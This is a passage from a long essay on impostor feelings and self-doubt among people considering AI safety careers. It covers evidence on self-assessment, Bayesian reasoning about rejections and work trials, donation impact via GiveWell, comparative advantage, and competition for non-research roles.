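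Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. *Global prevalence of impostor phenomenon in medical students* (Vera-Ponce, Huaman-Vega and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 studies and found an average prevalence of 54%. The four studies that sampled students at random averaged 36.5%, compared with 57.5% for the rest. People who feel like impostors may be more likely to answer a survey about it, but four studies aren't many, and they may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Gisselbaek and colleagues call the published figures "uninformative". A newcomer can safely conclude that the feeling is common, but not that their own self-doubt is misplaced.

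### How well people judge their own ability

In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29. If ratings and performance both follow a normal curve, someone who rates themselves lower than 84% of people do will, on average, perform at about the 39th percentile, and has a 38% chance of being better than average. A low opinion of your ability is therefore only weak evidence that your ability is low.

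The correlations between self-rated and measured ability ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. They were higher when people rated a specific ability, and when the task was familiar, simple or objectively scored. "I'm not smart enough for alignment research" is a broad judgement about complex, unfamiliar work that is hard to score objectively. "I can't work out why this training run failed" is much more likely to be accurate, and it also helps the person decide what to learn next.

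Feeling like an impostor may be even less informative than a low self-rating. In one study that Bravata and colleagues cover, students with high impostor scores worried more about a midterm and expected to do worse on it, but their grades didn't differ significantly from other students' grades. Three other studies found no link between impostor scores and students' overall grades. In a group of 115 people that included doctors, lawyers and graduate students, those with higher impostor scores were less confident on a test but no less accurate.

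Most of these people had already got into a university or profession, so the studies mostly leave out people who doubted their ability and were turned away. The evidence on employees is less consistent. Bravata and colleagues associate impostor feelings with worse job performance, whereas the Software Sustainability Institute quotes research in which employees with more impostor thoughts performed no worse and got on better with people. Where performance does suffer, the doubt could be the cause, since someone who hides drafts they think are bad will get less help with them.

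Groups can also differ in confidence without differing in ability. Gisselbaek and colleagues summarise a 2020 review of 31 studies in medicine, 24 of which found that men were more confident than women about things like their clinical knowledge and skills. The review found no evidence of a difference in performance at any stage of training.

### Luisa Rodriguez's account

In *My experience with imposter syndrome* (80,000 Hours, 2022), EA researcher Luisa Rodriguez says she was the only first-year student in her biology department to get a research internship at the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious US medical institution. She decided she had got it by meeting the right person and saying things that sounded smart. Years later, William MacAskill read her work on nuclear war and asked her to do research for his next book. This made her feel worse, because she thought she had now fooled someone about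 work that really mattered.

After about six months, MacAskill asked her to be his chief of staff. She didn't want the job but eventually took it, and her anxiety led to her first major episode of depression. She also turned down a chance to make grants to reduce the risk of nuclear winter, because she didn't want anyone, including herself, to find out that she was bad at grantmaking. When a friend suggested that imposter syndrome might be her biggest limitation, she thought that might apply to other people but that she was an actual imposter.

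Rodriguez believed she was terrible at her job but excellent at seeming good at it. She also believed her colleagues were exceptionally smart, yet not smart enough to see through her. She now thinks these beliefs contradicted each other.

The argument that experts would have noticed if someone weren't good enough is a good one for people whose colleagues have seen a lot of their work. MacAskill had worked with Rodriguez for half a year before he offered her the promotion, but she had put off showing him her drafts for months, so he had seen less of her work than he might have. Experts who have only read a CV are much easier to fool. And many newcomers have never had a job or a grant in the field, so they can't reassure themselves this way.

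A therapist helped Rodriguez see that the ways she protected herself also stopped her from learning anything. If she secretly worked long hours, she could credit any praise to them. So she began running small experiments, such as cutting unnecessary caveats from her reports, sharing early drafts, telling her manager exactly how long each task had taken, and asking directly for negative feedback.

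Some of the things she feared never happened. Her manager didn't complain about how long a report had taken, and people liked a podcast interview she was sure had gone terribly. But when she asked for criticism of her research, her manager gave her quite a lot. She concluded that she was a good but not phenomenal researcher, and great at project management and data analysis. Her doubts about her research had been partly right, but she had greatly exaggerated them and applied them to everything else she did.

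Others may not benefit as much from the same approach. Gisselbaek and colleagues found 30 studies of ways to reduce impostor feelings, but only five were randomised trials. Coaching and online self-study showed some promise. However, the trials measured impostor scores, and a lower score means only that someone feels less like a fraud. Their score could fall because they judge themselves more accurately or because they have become overconfident.

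### When the doubt is right

Later in 2022, an EA Forum user who was sure they had impostor syndrome asked how to know when the feeling was merited. One test they already used was whether they had fully tried something and failed, or had been too afraid to try properly. But often they had tried several times without much conviction, and they couldn't tell whether they were a bad fit or just had a mental block.

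When someone fails without trying hard, the failure is poor evidence about their ability. It may still be decent evidence about their fit for a job, because whatever held them back would affect their work too. A person who has avoided writing code for two years because it frightens them might turn out to be a good programmer, but until the fear eases, they will probably do badly in a job that consists of writing code.

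A commenter on *Countering imposter syndrome*, a 2019 EA Forum post by Julia Wise, complained that they had never seen anything on the subject admit that the reader might really be less competent, and asked how bad that would be. They argued that people in competitive jobs should worry about whether they are blocking someone better, and so should compare themselves with the rejected candidates rather than their colleagues. Someone who is the weakest of ten researchers but better than the eleventh candidate would make things worse by resigning. Another commenter, who had bad imposter syndrome, found this sort of reasoning useful in calm moments but said it didn't stop the feeling when it was strong.

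VictorW (2025), in *Imposter syndrome is not always irrational*, objects to treating impostor feelings as inaccurate thinking. The full essay, *A neurodivergent take on imposter syndrome*, gives the example of Alice, who leaves her job to found a start-up. The company does well and wins awards, but Alice is learning most of her tasks as she goes, and the company's success may have depended on a single chance meeting. She can't know how it would have done without that meeting, so she can reasonably suspect that she isn't very skilled and got lucky. VictorW adds that people who expect others to reject them have often been rejected before, by a parent, a teacher or a group of friends.

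Alice has good reason to be unsure of her ability, but Clance and Imes's clients were convinced that they weren't intelligent. An ambiguous success doesn't support that conclusion any more than it supports thinking you are brilliant. A fear that comes from what a teacher said twenty years ago is understandable, but it is poor evidence about whether someone can run an experiment today. In a reply to a comment, VictorW says that people would do better to ask what led to a situation and what they would change next time than to ask whether they were being irrational. That may well be kinder and more useful in therapy, but someone choosing a career still needs to know whether their belief about their ability is true.

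The LessWrong writer johnswentworth goes much further in *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), arguing that impostor feelings are correct in most cases. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, can look at a research proposal and explain which known obstacle it will run into. According to johnswentworth, the median person in machine learning can't do this and mostly tries things to see what works, so their sense that they are pretending to be experts is accurate.

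On this view, a person can be right that they don't really know what they are doing and still be as good as most of their colleagues, who don't know either. They can also be useful. According to johnswentworth, people without any deep understanding may make most of the progress in a field where plenty of easy discoveries remain and people quickly find out what works. He advises treating learning as your main job and, when an experiment fails mysteriously, investigating until you know exactly why.

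When a reader asked what observations his view of the median researcher was based on, johnswentworth said it was mostly an overall impression from years of dealing with people in the field. That isn't enough to support his claim of "in most cases". He also sets a very high standard, since hardly anyone understands their field as well as Bengio does. But if someone has correctly noticed, as he describes, that they can't explain why their experiments work, telling them that everyone feels this way doesn't help.

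Charles Sutton, a researcher, writes in *Stress in Research. Part V* (2018) that telling himself he is good enough doesn't work either, because he can see that other people are better. He tries to think about the task in front of him instead, and has decided that it doesn't matter how good he is as long as he loves the work, he keeps learning and people are willing to pay him. This seems sensible for someone who already has a research job. But someone deciding whether to leave a secure job for a six-month grant can't ignore how good they are, because they don't yet know whether anyone will pay them.

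### What a rejection shows

The evidence newcomers get most often is a rejection, and they can easily estimate how much it should change their minds. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 30% chance she is a good fit for AI safety research, meaning that she would do well compared with others who might do it. She applies to a fellowship that accepts 10% of the good fits who apply and 1% of other applicants.

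Imagine 1,000 applicants like Carla. Of the 300 good fits, 30 get in and 270 don't. Of the other 700, seven get in and 693 don't. The fellowship rejects 963 people, and 270 of them, or 28%, are good fits. Carla's rejection should therefore lower her estimate from 30% to 28%. The change is small because the programme rejects nearly everyone, including most good fits. The acceptance rate in this example is 3.7%, which is within the range of the real fellowships.

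The same method works for other kinds of evidence, such as the work trial in the table, in which an employer gives a candidate a sample of the job to do. Suppose 70% of good fits pass the trial and 20% of other people do.

| What Carla learns | Chance that she is a good fit |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One fellowship rejected her | 28% |
| Five fellowships rejected her, independently of each other | 21% |
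| She failed a work trial | 14% |
| She passed a work trial | 60% |
| A fellowship accepted her | 81% |

By these numbers, failing one work trial is about as discouraging as ten independent rejections. The percentages are invented, and a different starting estimate would give a different result. But a rejection from a very selective programme is weak evidence if the programme also rejects most good fits.

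The stage at which a rejection comes matters a lot. Suppose the fellowship begins with a screening stage that half of good fits and a tenth of other people pass. It then makes offers to 20% of the remaining good fits and 10% of the others, so it still accepts 10% of good fits and 1% of everyone else. Carla's estimate that she is a good fit should fall to 19% if she is rejected at the screening stage, but rise to 66% if she is rejected at the final stage, because passing the screening is much stronger evidence that she is a good fit than the final rejection is that she isn't. The rejection email might be the same in both cases, so it is worth asking which stage she reached.

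The figure for five rejections assumes they are independent, but they won't be. Carla will probably send every programme much the same CV, with the same references and the same gaps. The people choosing applicants may also know each other and look for similar things. If none of them knows anyone who has worked with Carla, her chances could suffer at every programme, because employers in AI safety put a lot of weight on recommendations from researchers they trust.

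Suppose, as an extreme case, that applicants have no chance without a well-known referee. 20% of good fits and 2% of other people have one, and those who do have a 50% chance at each programme. The acceptance rates are still 10% for good fits and 1% for others. But after five rejections, the chance that Carla is a good fit is 26% rather than 21%, because the first rejection suggested that she probably had no suitable referee and the other four mostly repeated that information.

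Repeated rejections can still be strong evidence that an application won't succeed, even when they are weak evidence about the person who wrote it. Carla's chance of getting into a sixth programme would now be about one in 800, compared with one in 27 at the start. She would do better to spend the next few months working with someone who could recommend her than to send the same application again.

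### Getting better evidence

You can get one senior person's opinion quickly, and it is hard to forget, but its value depends on what that person has seen. The senior person who gave the 2015 workshop verdict, and later took it back, had based it on the participant's school mathematics. Praise can be just as unreliable, as Denise Melchin found. Experts often disagree even when they have something concrete to judge, as the researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* did.

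Suppose a senior researcher, after a ten-minute chat, would discourage 40% of people who are good fits and 60% of people who aren't. If they discourage Carla, her estimate of the chance that she is a good fit should fall from 30% to 22%. She can learn more by asking what they based their opinion on and which role they had in mind. "You'd struggle with theory because you haven't done any proofs" is something she can check, and it leaves experimental work open.

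Candid feedback on a piece of work is usually better, because the person giving it has something specific to look at. But candid feedback can be hard to get, because most people are polite to newcomers. Rodriguez heard the most useful criticism of her research only after she asked for it. Asking which part of the work was weakest, or whether the reader would want to supervise the next project, makes criticism easier to give.

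Carla could also write down what she expects the reader to think before she hears from them. Another EA Forum writer with impostor syndrome noticed that she had both a fairly calm and a panicked opinion of her own work, and that her supervisor's feedback usually matched the calm one. This made her trust the calm opinion more, even when the feedback was negative. If Carla's predictions are much too gloomy several times in a row, she has direct evidence that she underrates herself, while accurate predictions would be a reason to take her doubts more seriously.

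Carla doesn't need anyone to select her before she tries a small project. She could spend a few weekends trying to reproduce a published experiment and compare her result with the published one. She should set a time limit and decide beforehand what would count as doing well, or she may finish and conclude that it must have been easy. It will also help to have someone experienced look at the result, since a beginner can't easily tell how long the work should have taken or which mistakes are normal.

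AI agents can now do much of the coding, so finishing a project is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be. How Carla responded when the numbers looked wrong is probably better evidence than whether she got the code to run. Finding out whether she would choose good research questions takes much longer than a three-weekend project.

A work trial is closest to the real job, and the employer knows what good work looks like. But many people never get one, because employers tend to offer them only to candidates who have passed earlier stages. A trial can also give the wrong result. With the numbers above, 30% of good fits fail, perhaps because they were ill that week or had never used the employer's tools. If Carla failed one trial and passed another, and the two were independent, her estimate would be 36%, slightly higher than her starting estimate.

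Before taking any of these tests, Carla should ask herself what she would believe if it went well. Passing the work trial should raise her estimate to 60%, and failing should lower it to 14%. If she already knows she would put a pass down to luck or a generous marker, she isn't testing her ability, and she shouldn't treat a failure as proof that her doubts were correct.

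## Can a person of ordinary ability do much good?

Suppose a few projects and a work trial confirm Carla's fear that she has ordinary ability and won't be good at AI safety research. She can probably still do a great deal of good, and the clearest evidence is what a tenth of an ordinary salary can buy. The other reassurances people might offer her are weaker than they sound.

### Falling short of the maximum

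A friend of Julia Fabienne Sandkühler's thought that most people can't have an impact because you need to be among the best 0.1% to 1% in your field. In *Can I Have Impact If I'm Average?*, Sandkühler (2021) says she had heard this from quite a few people interested in EA, and that it had discouraged some of them. At a careers workshop she led for scholarship students, one participant realised that another career would do much more good and decided that their work so far had been worthless. Sandkühler replied that the participant seemed to have improved people's lives noticeably, and that having a better option didn't change that.

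Sandkühler's explanation is that people can't feel how good the best outcomes are. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, pulling one child out of a river would feel like a 50, and that the best career open to anyone saves 1,000 lives. The career can only feel like a 100, because feelings stop there. Someone who starts from the career and works downwards rates saving one life at a thousandth of that, or 0.1. Someone who starts from the child and works upwards rates the career at 50,000, which nobody can feel, but still rates saving the child at 50. She thinks people who despair about their impact are working downwards.

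Hutchinson (2018) similarly argued in *Keeping Absolutes in Mind* that comparing charities and jobs is useful for choosing between them, because they differ so much, but that what matters in the end is how many children receive treatment for worms.

*Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) reports experiments in which people felt less good about helping some children when they were aware of others they couldn't help. This shows that irrelevant comparisons can spoil the satisfaction of helping, but the experiments didn't test the comparison Carla is making, which is with people more talented than she is.

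The argument correctly shows that a smaller amount of good is worth doing, but a person still has to find some good they can do. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of a field's valuable results, a newcomer who takes up their time can even do harm.

Sandkühler also leaves open whether the top 1% have nearly all the impact. One commenter doubted it, partly because fame is a poor guide to who contributed what. They added that even if contributions are very unequal, it is hard to predict who will make the big ones. People they respected in EA had once told them they weren't cut out for a certain kind of work, but the commenter tried it anyway and now thinks those people were wrong. Another commenter had left biomedical research for data science to earn to give, after a PhD in India that they felt limited their prospects. They thought it likely that academic research is worthwhile only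 for the top 0.1%, though they found this discouraging.

A blunter EA Forum commenter wrote that someone less smart than the average person in EA will, on average, do less good than others there. This is probably true, and Sandkühler could accept it, because someone can do less good than unusually capable people and still do a lot.

### What a tenth of a median salary can do

Donating is the easiest way to put a number on how much good a person can do. The median full-time worker in the US earned $1,232 a week before tax in the third quarter of 2026, or about $64,000 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Someone with that income who gave 10%, as members of Giving What We Can pledge to do, would donate about $6,400 a year.

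GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* lists four and gives the average cost per life saved for the grants GiveWell directed to each in 2022–2024. Vitamin A supplements cost $3,500 per life saved, malaria medicine $4,000, cash incentives for vaccination $4,500 and mosquito nets $5,500. A net costs about $6, but most people who receive one would have survived without it, and the estimate implies it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death.

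At these prices, the median earner's gift saves between 1.2 and 1.8 lives a year. The table also covers workers aged 25 and over with different levels of education. Its last column uses $8,500, the top of GiveWell staff's range for individual vitamin A programmes.

| Median full-time US worker | 10% of a year's pay | Lives saved a year at $3,500 each | At $5,500 | At $8,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
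| No high school diploma | $4,259 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| High school, no college | $5,164 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All workers | $6,406 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | $9,110 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The typical graduate can give only about twice as much as the typical person who didn't finish high school, though education isn't the same as ability.

These sums assume that a donor works all year, gives a tenth of their pay before tax, and gets the average price that GiveWell's grants achieved in the past. The last assumption is the least reliable. GiveWell (2021) shows why with a hypothetical example involving the Against Malaria Foundation, the net charity among the four. The foundation can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and another $2 million where it is milder, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but if the first million has already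 arrived, the next donor pays $8,000 per life saved. Choosing a particular charity doesn't avoid this, because GiveWell may respond by moving some of its own money from that charity to the next best programme.

Doing the same amount of good through GiveWell probably costs more this year. GiveWell compares programmes with the good done by giving cash to people living on about $2.15 a day. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell used to fund only programmes at least eight times as good as this benchmark and now accepts six times. A programme that just meets the new threshold does a quarter less good per dollar than one that just met the old threshold. The billion dollars comes from Coefficient Giving, previously called Open Philanthropy. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also says that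 extra money given through GiveWell will do less good than it did in the past couple of years.

Adding $6,400 a year to that still seems worthwhile, because GiveWell says the need far exceeds its funds. GiveWell has a reason to say so, since it is asking for donations, but Coefficient Giving's new minimum for health grants, a year of healthy life for every $100, gives a rough check. At that price, $6,400 buys 64 healthy years, or most of a lifetime, every year.

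GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. They depend on judgements such as whether a programme works as well in practice as it did in a study. But the conclusion holds even if the numbers are far off. If saving a life cost three times the $5,500 figure, a median earner who gave 10% would still save one about every two and a half years, or around 15 over a 40-year career. The career total assumes that pay and the cost of saving a life stay in proportion, which isn't guaranteed. Coefficient Giving expects good opportunities to become more expensive as more money arrives, and thinks advanced AI might eventually make the world so rich that it needs less of this kind of giving.

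Giving 10% can be hard. The median US worker's pay rose by 1.5% over the year while prices rose by 3.5%, and one EA Forum member pointed out that people have to consider their families, who may not care about EA. But a smaller gift still does good in proportion to its size. If saving a life costs $5,500, someone who gives 2% of a median salary saves one about every four years.

Donors don't need to be brilliant either, because they can leave the difficult work of evaluating charities to GiveWell's 79 researchers. *What should normal people do?*, an old LessWrong thread, asks how someone of average or below-average intelligence could best improve the world. The first suggestion in the opening post is to follow GiveWell's recommendations, which one commenter thought was the only advice on the list with much evidence behind it.

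It does matter whether donors take such advice. A commenter on Sandkühler's post brought up Robert Morin, a librarian who worked at the University of New Hampshire for nearly 50 years, lived very cheaply and left the university $4 million when he died in 2015. The university drew criticism for spending $1 million of it on a video scoreboard for its football team. At $5,500 per life, that million could have saved about 180 people, and choosing where to give it would have been easier than saving it.

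Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* reports that about 20,000 pledgers and donors record around $80 million in donations a year, or $4,000 each on average. A few rich members may account for much of that. The total is also less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving has promised GiveWell for 2026, and someone who compares their own gift with a billion dollars will feel that it is nothing.

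None of this will fully satisfy someone who believes AI is the most urgent problem. They can give to AI safety organisations, but there is no equally well-tested estimate of what $6,400 achieves there. They may also have wanted to do the work themselves.

### Working with someone who is better at everything

Even the least capable person on a team can be useful because of what economists call comparative advantage. *The Parable of the Talents* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses this idea to console readers who feel stupid. A friend of Alexander's called the principle one of the most inspirational things they had ever read, because they thought it proved that everyone can contribute.

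Suppose A and B run a small research organisation. In a year, A can produce 10 units of research or 10 of operations, and B can produce 1 unit of research or 4 of operations. A is better at both. If each spends half the year on each task, A produces 5 units of research and 5 of operations, while B produces 0.5 and 2. Together they produce 5.5 units of research and 7 of operations.

If B does only operations, B produces four units, so A needs to produce three more to keep operations at seven. That takes A 30% of the year and leaves 70% for research.

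| Who does what | Research | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both split their time equally | 5.5 | 7 |
| B does only operations and A fills the gap | 7 | 7 |
| A works alone and does the same amount of operations | 3 | 7 |

The organisation gains 1.5 units of research without losing any operations, because A gives up one unit of research for each unit of operations, while B gives up only a quarter of a unit. B could produce one unit of research in a year, but by taking over operations B frees A to produce four more, as the last row shows.

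The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that B takes none of A's time and already has the job. If managing B takes more than 40% of A's year, the organisation would do better without B. If there is only one vacancy and someone else can produce eight units of operations, a sensible employer will hire that person. B then has to find work elsewhere, and comparative advantage guarantees only that B could do something useful if someone organised and paid for it.

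It also doesn't guarantee a living. If a unit of operations is worth $5,000, B's year is worth $20,000 however well A and B divide the work. Alexander himself joked that the theory doesn't hold in real life for a couple of reasons. A LessWrong reader didn't find it inspiring, pointing out that the worst person in the world at everything would earn something, but most likely less than it costs to stay alive, and that any good this person did might not outweigh the harm from their mistakes.

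People also find it hard to work out their comparative advantage. Unlike B in the example, who knows exactly what A can do, real job hunters don't know who else is available. A writer who hired for the Centre for Effective Altruism described candidates who reason that they are the best in the world at optimising their employer's obscure database, so they should stay and leave EA jobs to others. But they might do more good as a mediocre graphic designer at an EA organisation that badly needs one. The writer advised them to apply anyway, because only the employer can see the whole pool of candidates.

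A software engineer who commented on this advice thought they were better at engineering than writing. But they had had little luck applying for engineering jobs in EA, while their entries in EA writing contests had won small prizes. EA has a lot of good engineers, so they wondered whether they would be more useful as a writer. A few rejections are weak evidence about ability, as in Carla's case, but they can still help show what a community is short of.

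Some people never get such a clear hint. One of Alexander's readers had spent years trying to find out what he was good at and enjoyed, and changing jobs twice hadn't helped. He had begun to wonder whether he should instead work on becoming excellent at the job he had.

Alexander applied the idea to himself by practising medicine and donating to people whose talents he lacked. He said that if he had an IQ of 70, he would still want to do whatever he was relatively best at, even digging ditches, and give away part of the little he earned. That work might pay more than he expected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts median full-time pay in construction and extraction at $1,172 a week, only 5% below the median for all workers, though someone with an IQ of 70 would probably earn less. Donating a tenth of that $1,172 each week would save about one life a year, at $5,500 per life. Comparative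 advantage alone doesn't show that B's contribution is large, but when lives can be saved this cheaply, even a small amount of money can do a lot of good.

### Whether worth depends on ability

Carla could accept all this and still feel inferior to the researchers she pays for. Alexander separately claims that a person's worth shouldn't rest on their ability at all. Some of his patients, whom he describes as ordinary, reasonable people, couldn't tell him what 100 minus 7 is. If the only comfort we can offer someone who feels stupid is that they could become a great scientist by trying hard enough, we imply that these patients are worthless.

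Alexander also doubts that getting cleverer would stop people feeling inadequate. He felt inadequate compared with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was in awe of the mathematician Terence Tao. By Alexander's reckoning, even a reader at the first percentile for IQ in his blog's survey was at about the 85th percentile of the population. He concludes that if such a reader gained 40 IQ points, they would just feel inferior to more impressive people.

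This is a moral claim, so evidence about talent can't refute it, and it seems right. But it may not remove the disappointment. Someone who wanted to work on AI safety because they fear for their family can be sure of their own worth and still be sad that they can't help in the way they hoped.

Alexander also claims that believing in inborn differences relieves guilt. At school he won English prizes for essays he had barely worked on, while great effort in calculus earned him a C-minus. His younger brother joined his beginners' piano class, quickly became its best student and later became a professional musician. Alexander practised too, but sounded terrible. If ability depended only on effort, he would deserve credit for the essays and blame for the calculus, and both seemed unfair to him.

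The stakes were higher in his career. He had read an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that delay in curing ageing would cause more deaths than Canada has people. He had tried biology research, was bad at it and hated it. He thought that if anyone could do it with enough grit, he was a monster who had let all those people die, but if he lacked the aptitude, he was right to do something else.

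Even if Alexander could have become a decent biologist after ten miserable years, he might have done more good as a doctor who donated, and few people think morality requires ten miserable years of anyone. So a person can excuse themselves from such a path without settling how much of ability is inborn. The parable in his essay's title isn't purely comforting, though. A master gives three servants different amounts of silver, measured in "talents", and judges them by what they do with it. He punishes the servant who received least for burying it.

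Some readers found the essay discouraging. One quoted Alexander's remark that perhaps only the person with the highest IQ in the world could feel good about themselves, and replied sarcastically that this was encouraging. Alexander was arguing that people should stop basing their self-respect on intelligence. But a reader who still does so after accepting that ability is largely fixed will feel worse than before.

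A commenter on *The Parable of the Talents* objected that most results depend on both ability and effort. Crediting results almost entirely to ability may stop people from blaming themselves, but it also gives them much less reason to try. Another asked whether it is ethical or wise to spread false hope. A third argued that most of the value of intelligence comes from the knowledge people gain with it, which takes work however clever they are. If so, Carla has a good reason to study even if she is right that she will never be quick.

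Other readers thought that Alexander had misjudged his limits. An experienced maths teacher guessed that years of mediocre teaching had left him with misunderstandings, and that a good tutor could still get him through calculus, though the teacher also said that hardly anyone in the lower half of the IQ distribution could fully understand calculus. To show that Alexander's difficulty began before calculus, the teacher offered three questions on school maths, such as explaining why Pythagoras' theorem is true well enough to satisfy a bright 12-year-old. But someone who had earned mostly As in calculus at a very selective university replied that they weren't sure they could answer any of them. The ability these questions test may be worth having, but people can evidently pass calculus without it.

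A mathematician who had a PhD and had taught calculus for six semesters went further and told Alexander he was good at maths. In *The Truth About Mathematical Ability*, the first post in the same series, the mathematician had argued that common tests measure only some of the abilities that maths requires. The mathematician had failed geometry at about 14 and later become the best calculus student in a year of about 650. They thought Alexander's strong sense of beauty, which showed in his writing, mattered more than his grade, because struggling with school calculus was like struggling with scales on the piano.

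Two commenters weren't persuaded. One thought Alexander might do well in group theory, an abstract branch of algebra, but that this was different from being good at maths in general. The other, who worked as a research and industrial mathematician, said they wouldn't give a problem to someone who kept making mistakes in calculations. They also said that a person without the drive to do mathematics isn't a mathematician, however good their mathematical taste.

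Alexander's evidence about his limits in calculus was one school course, and his critics were judging mostly from his essays. Nobody taught him calculus again to find out whether he was right. If he was wrong, the mistake probably did him little harm, since he became a doctor and a widely read writer. A similar mistake could do more harm to someone who gives up AI safety after one bad course and has no other talent to fall back on.

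## Are the other roles easier to get?

People who doubt that they are clever enough for research often hear that they could contribute some other way, perhaps by running an organisation's finances or working in policy. Those jobs are hard to get too. Employers mostly want experience, knowledge of the field and someone who can vouch for the applicant, and these are not always easier to acquire than brilliance.

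### What the jobs are and what they demand

80,000 Hours labels each vacancy on its job board with the main skills it needs. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the labels on AI safety and security vacancies between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common label, but 57% of these vacancies didn't have it. A vacancy could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

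| Skill | All 3,654 vacancies | 645 at six AI companies | 349 leadership roles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 43% | 37% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 7% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 49% | 6% |

The operations figures are probably a bit too high, because that label also covered strategy until mid-2024. Nearly half of the policy and software engineering vacancies also listed research, so someone avoiding research will find only about half as many jobs in either field as the table shows.

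In April 2026, Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and Constellation, an AI safety hub, described two kinds of operations work in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. "Hard" operations, such as finance and law, need professional expertise, but an organisation can usually hire an accountant who knows nothing about AI safety. This opens the jobs to accountants from outside the field, but it also increases the competition for them. Only 43 of the vacancies in those three years had the finance label.

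"Soft" operations includes running programmes and managing people, and employers usually want someone who already understands AI safety. People disagree about how long that takes to learn. A reader who did this work at a think tank thought a good manager could pick up a new field in two or three weeks. One of the people behind the announcement replied that programme managers in small organisations make strategic decisions every week, and that newcomers tend to make the wrong ones, sometimes for months. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) draws on a handful of interviews with people who run AI safety organisations, several of whom agreed with the reader, at least about experienced professionals.

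Field-building can matter a lot. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred people surveyed in the field said a specific field-building project was among the most important influences on their career choice. But a field-builder needs to know the organisations, the people and the arguments about strategy. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek, a former EA community organiser, describes needing a six-month fellowship to make the move and can't imagine doing it from outside the field without something similar.

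Zurek also wrote that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. A reader found this astounding, since environmental, religious and labour movements have been recruiting and organising people for decades. Those movements surely have experienced field-builders, but AI safety organisations may not recognise their experience, because hiring managers who have spent their careers in EA or AI safety can find outside backgrounds hard to assess.

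Policy work requires knowledge of government, patience with people who disagree, and clear writing for people who aren't experts. It often also requires living in Washington or Brussels, and some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, however able the applicant is. The fellowships that lead to these jobs are also competitive. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) repeats a remark by someone from GovAI, an AI governance institute, that its programme was so competitive that applying probably wasn't worth it. Even so, Zurek found that at least a few policy fellowships left places unfilled, which suggests that many applicants lacked something the programmes considered essential.

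Communications has fewer openings. The closest label, "outreach", appeared on 7% of all vacancies and 21% of those at non-profits. Kairos and Constellation say people who can communicate policy and research are among the hardest to find. But one communications executive with more than 20 years' experience replied that they had spent months taking courses and applying for advertised jobs without getting into the field. Another, who had as much experience and had already worked in both EA and AI safety, said in a separate discussion that people kept telling them their skills were needed, but they had seen no sign of a shortage.

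Engineers have more vacancies to choose from, especially at AI companies and especially if they know information security, which few AI safety programmes teach. But the jobs are demanding. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, found that the organisations wanted engineers who could make good design decisions about complex systems and lead work without much help. Someone who has just finished a programming course would still have a lot to learn.

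### Hundreds of applicants and nobody to hire

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, Ball (2025) says she applied for about 25 EA jobs in the first half of 2025. Most had 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had more than 1,200. She concluded that EA already had far more talented people than jobs. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that five hiring rounds she had run there attracted between 91 and 137 people each, although she thought a recent search for a careers adviser had attracted about 500.

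Many of these applicants may not be serious competition. One commenter guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 had made almost no effort, since people can now fill in applications automatically. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* similarly reported that its job board was sending organisations more weak candidates than it had in 2024.

Kairos and Constellation say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants. They say other vacancies often attract hundreds of applicants, but no more than five who meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence.

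If they are right, a job can be both very hard to fill and very hard to get. Suppose 300 people apply for a job managing a fellowship, and three of them are qualified. Another 300 apply for a research job, and 40 are qualified. The average applicant has a one in 300 chance of getting either job, but a qualified applicant has a one in three chance of getting the management job, compared with one in 40 for the research job. So "try operations instead" is excellent advice for the few people who are already qualified, but it is nearly useless to most others, at least until they have more experience.

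Kairos and Constellation had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because they were advertising a three-month residency for generalists, meaning people who run projects and organisations rather than do research. Their numbers also come from their own experience and from organisations they don't name. The interviews with people who run AI safety organisations were more mixed. Someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the jobs they filled were close to operations, but the head of a small research organisation said hiring for operations was no longer a problem there. Several participants thought the field had plenty of keen junior people and too few senior ones.

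Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal charities, replied to Ball with figures on the roughly 3,000 jobs it had published between 2021 and 2024. Organisations had readvertised 18% of the "high-impact" jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because the definition of "high-impact" included jobs that needed scarce skills, which one would expect organisations to readvertise more often.

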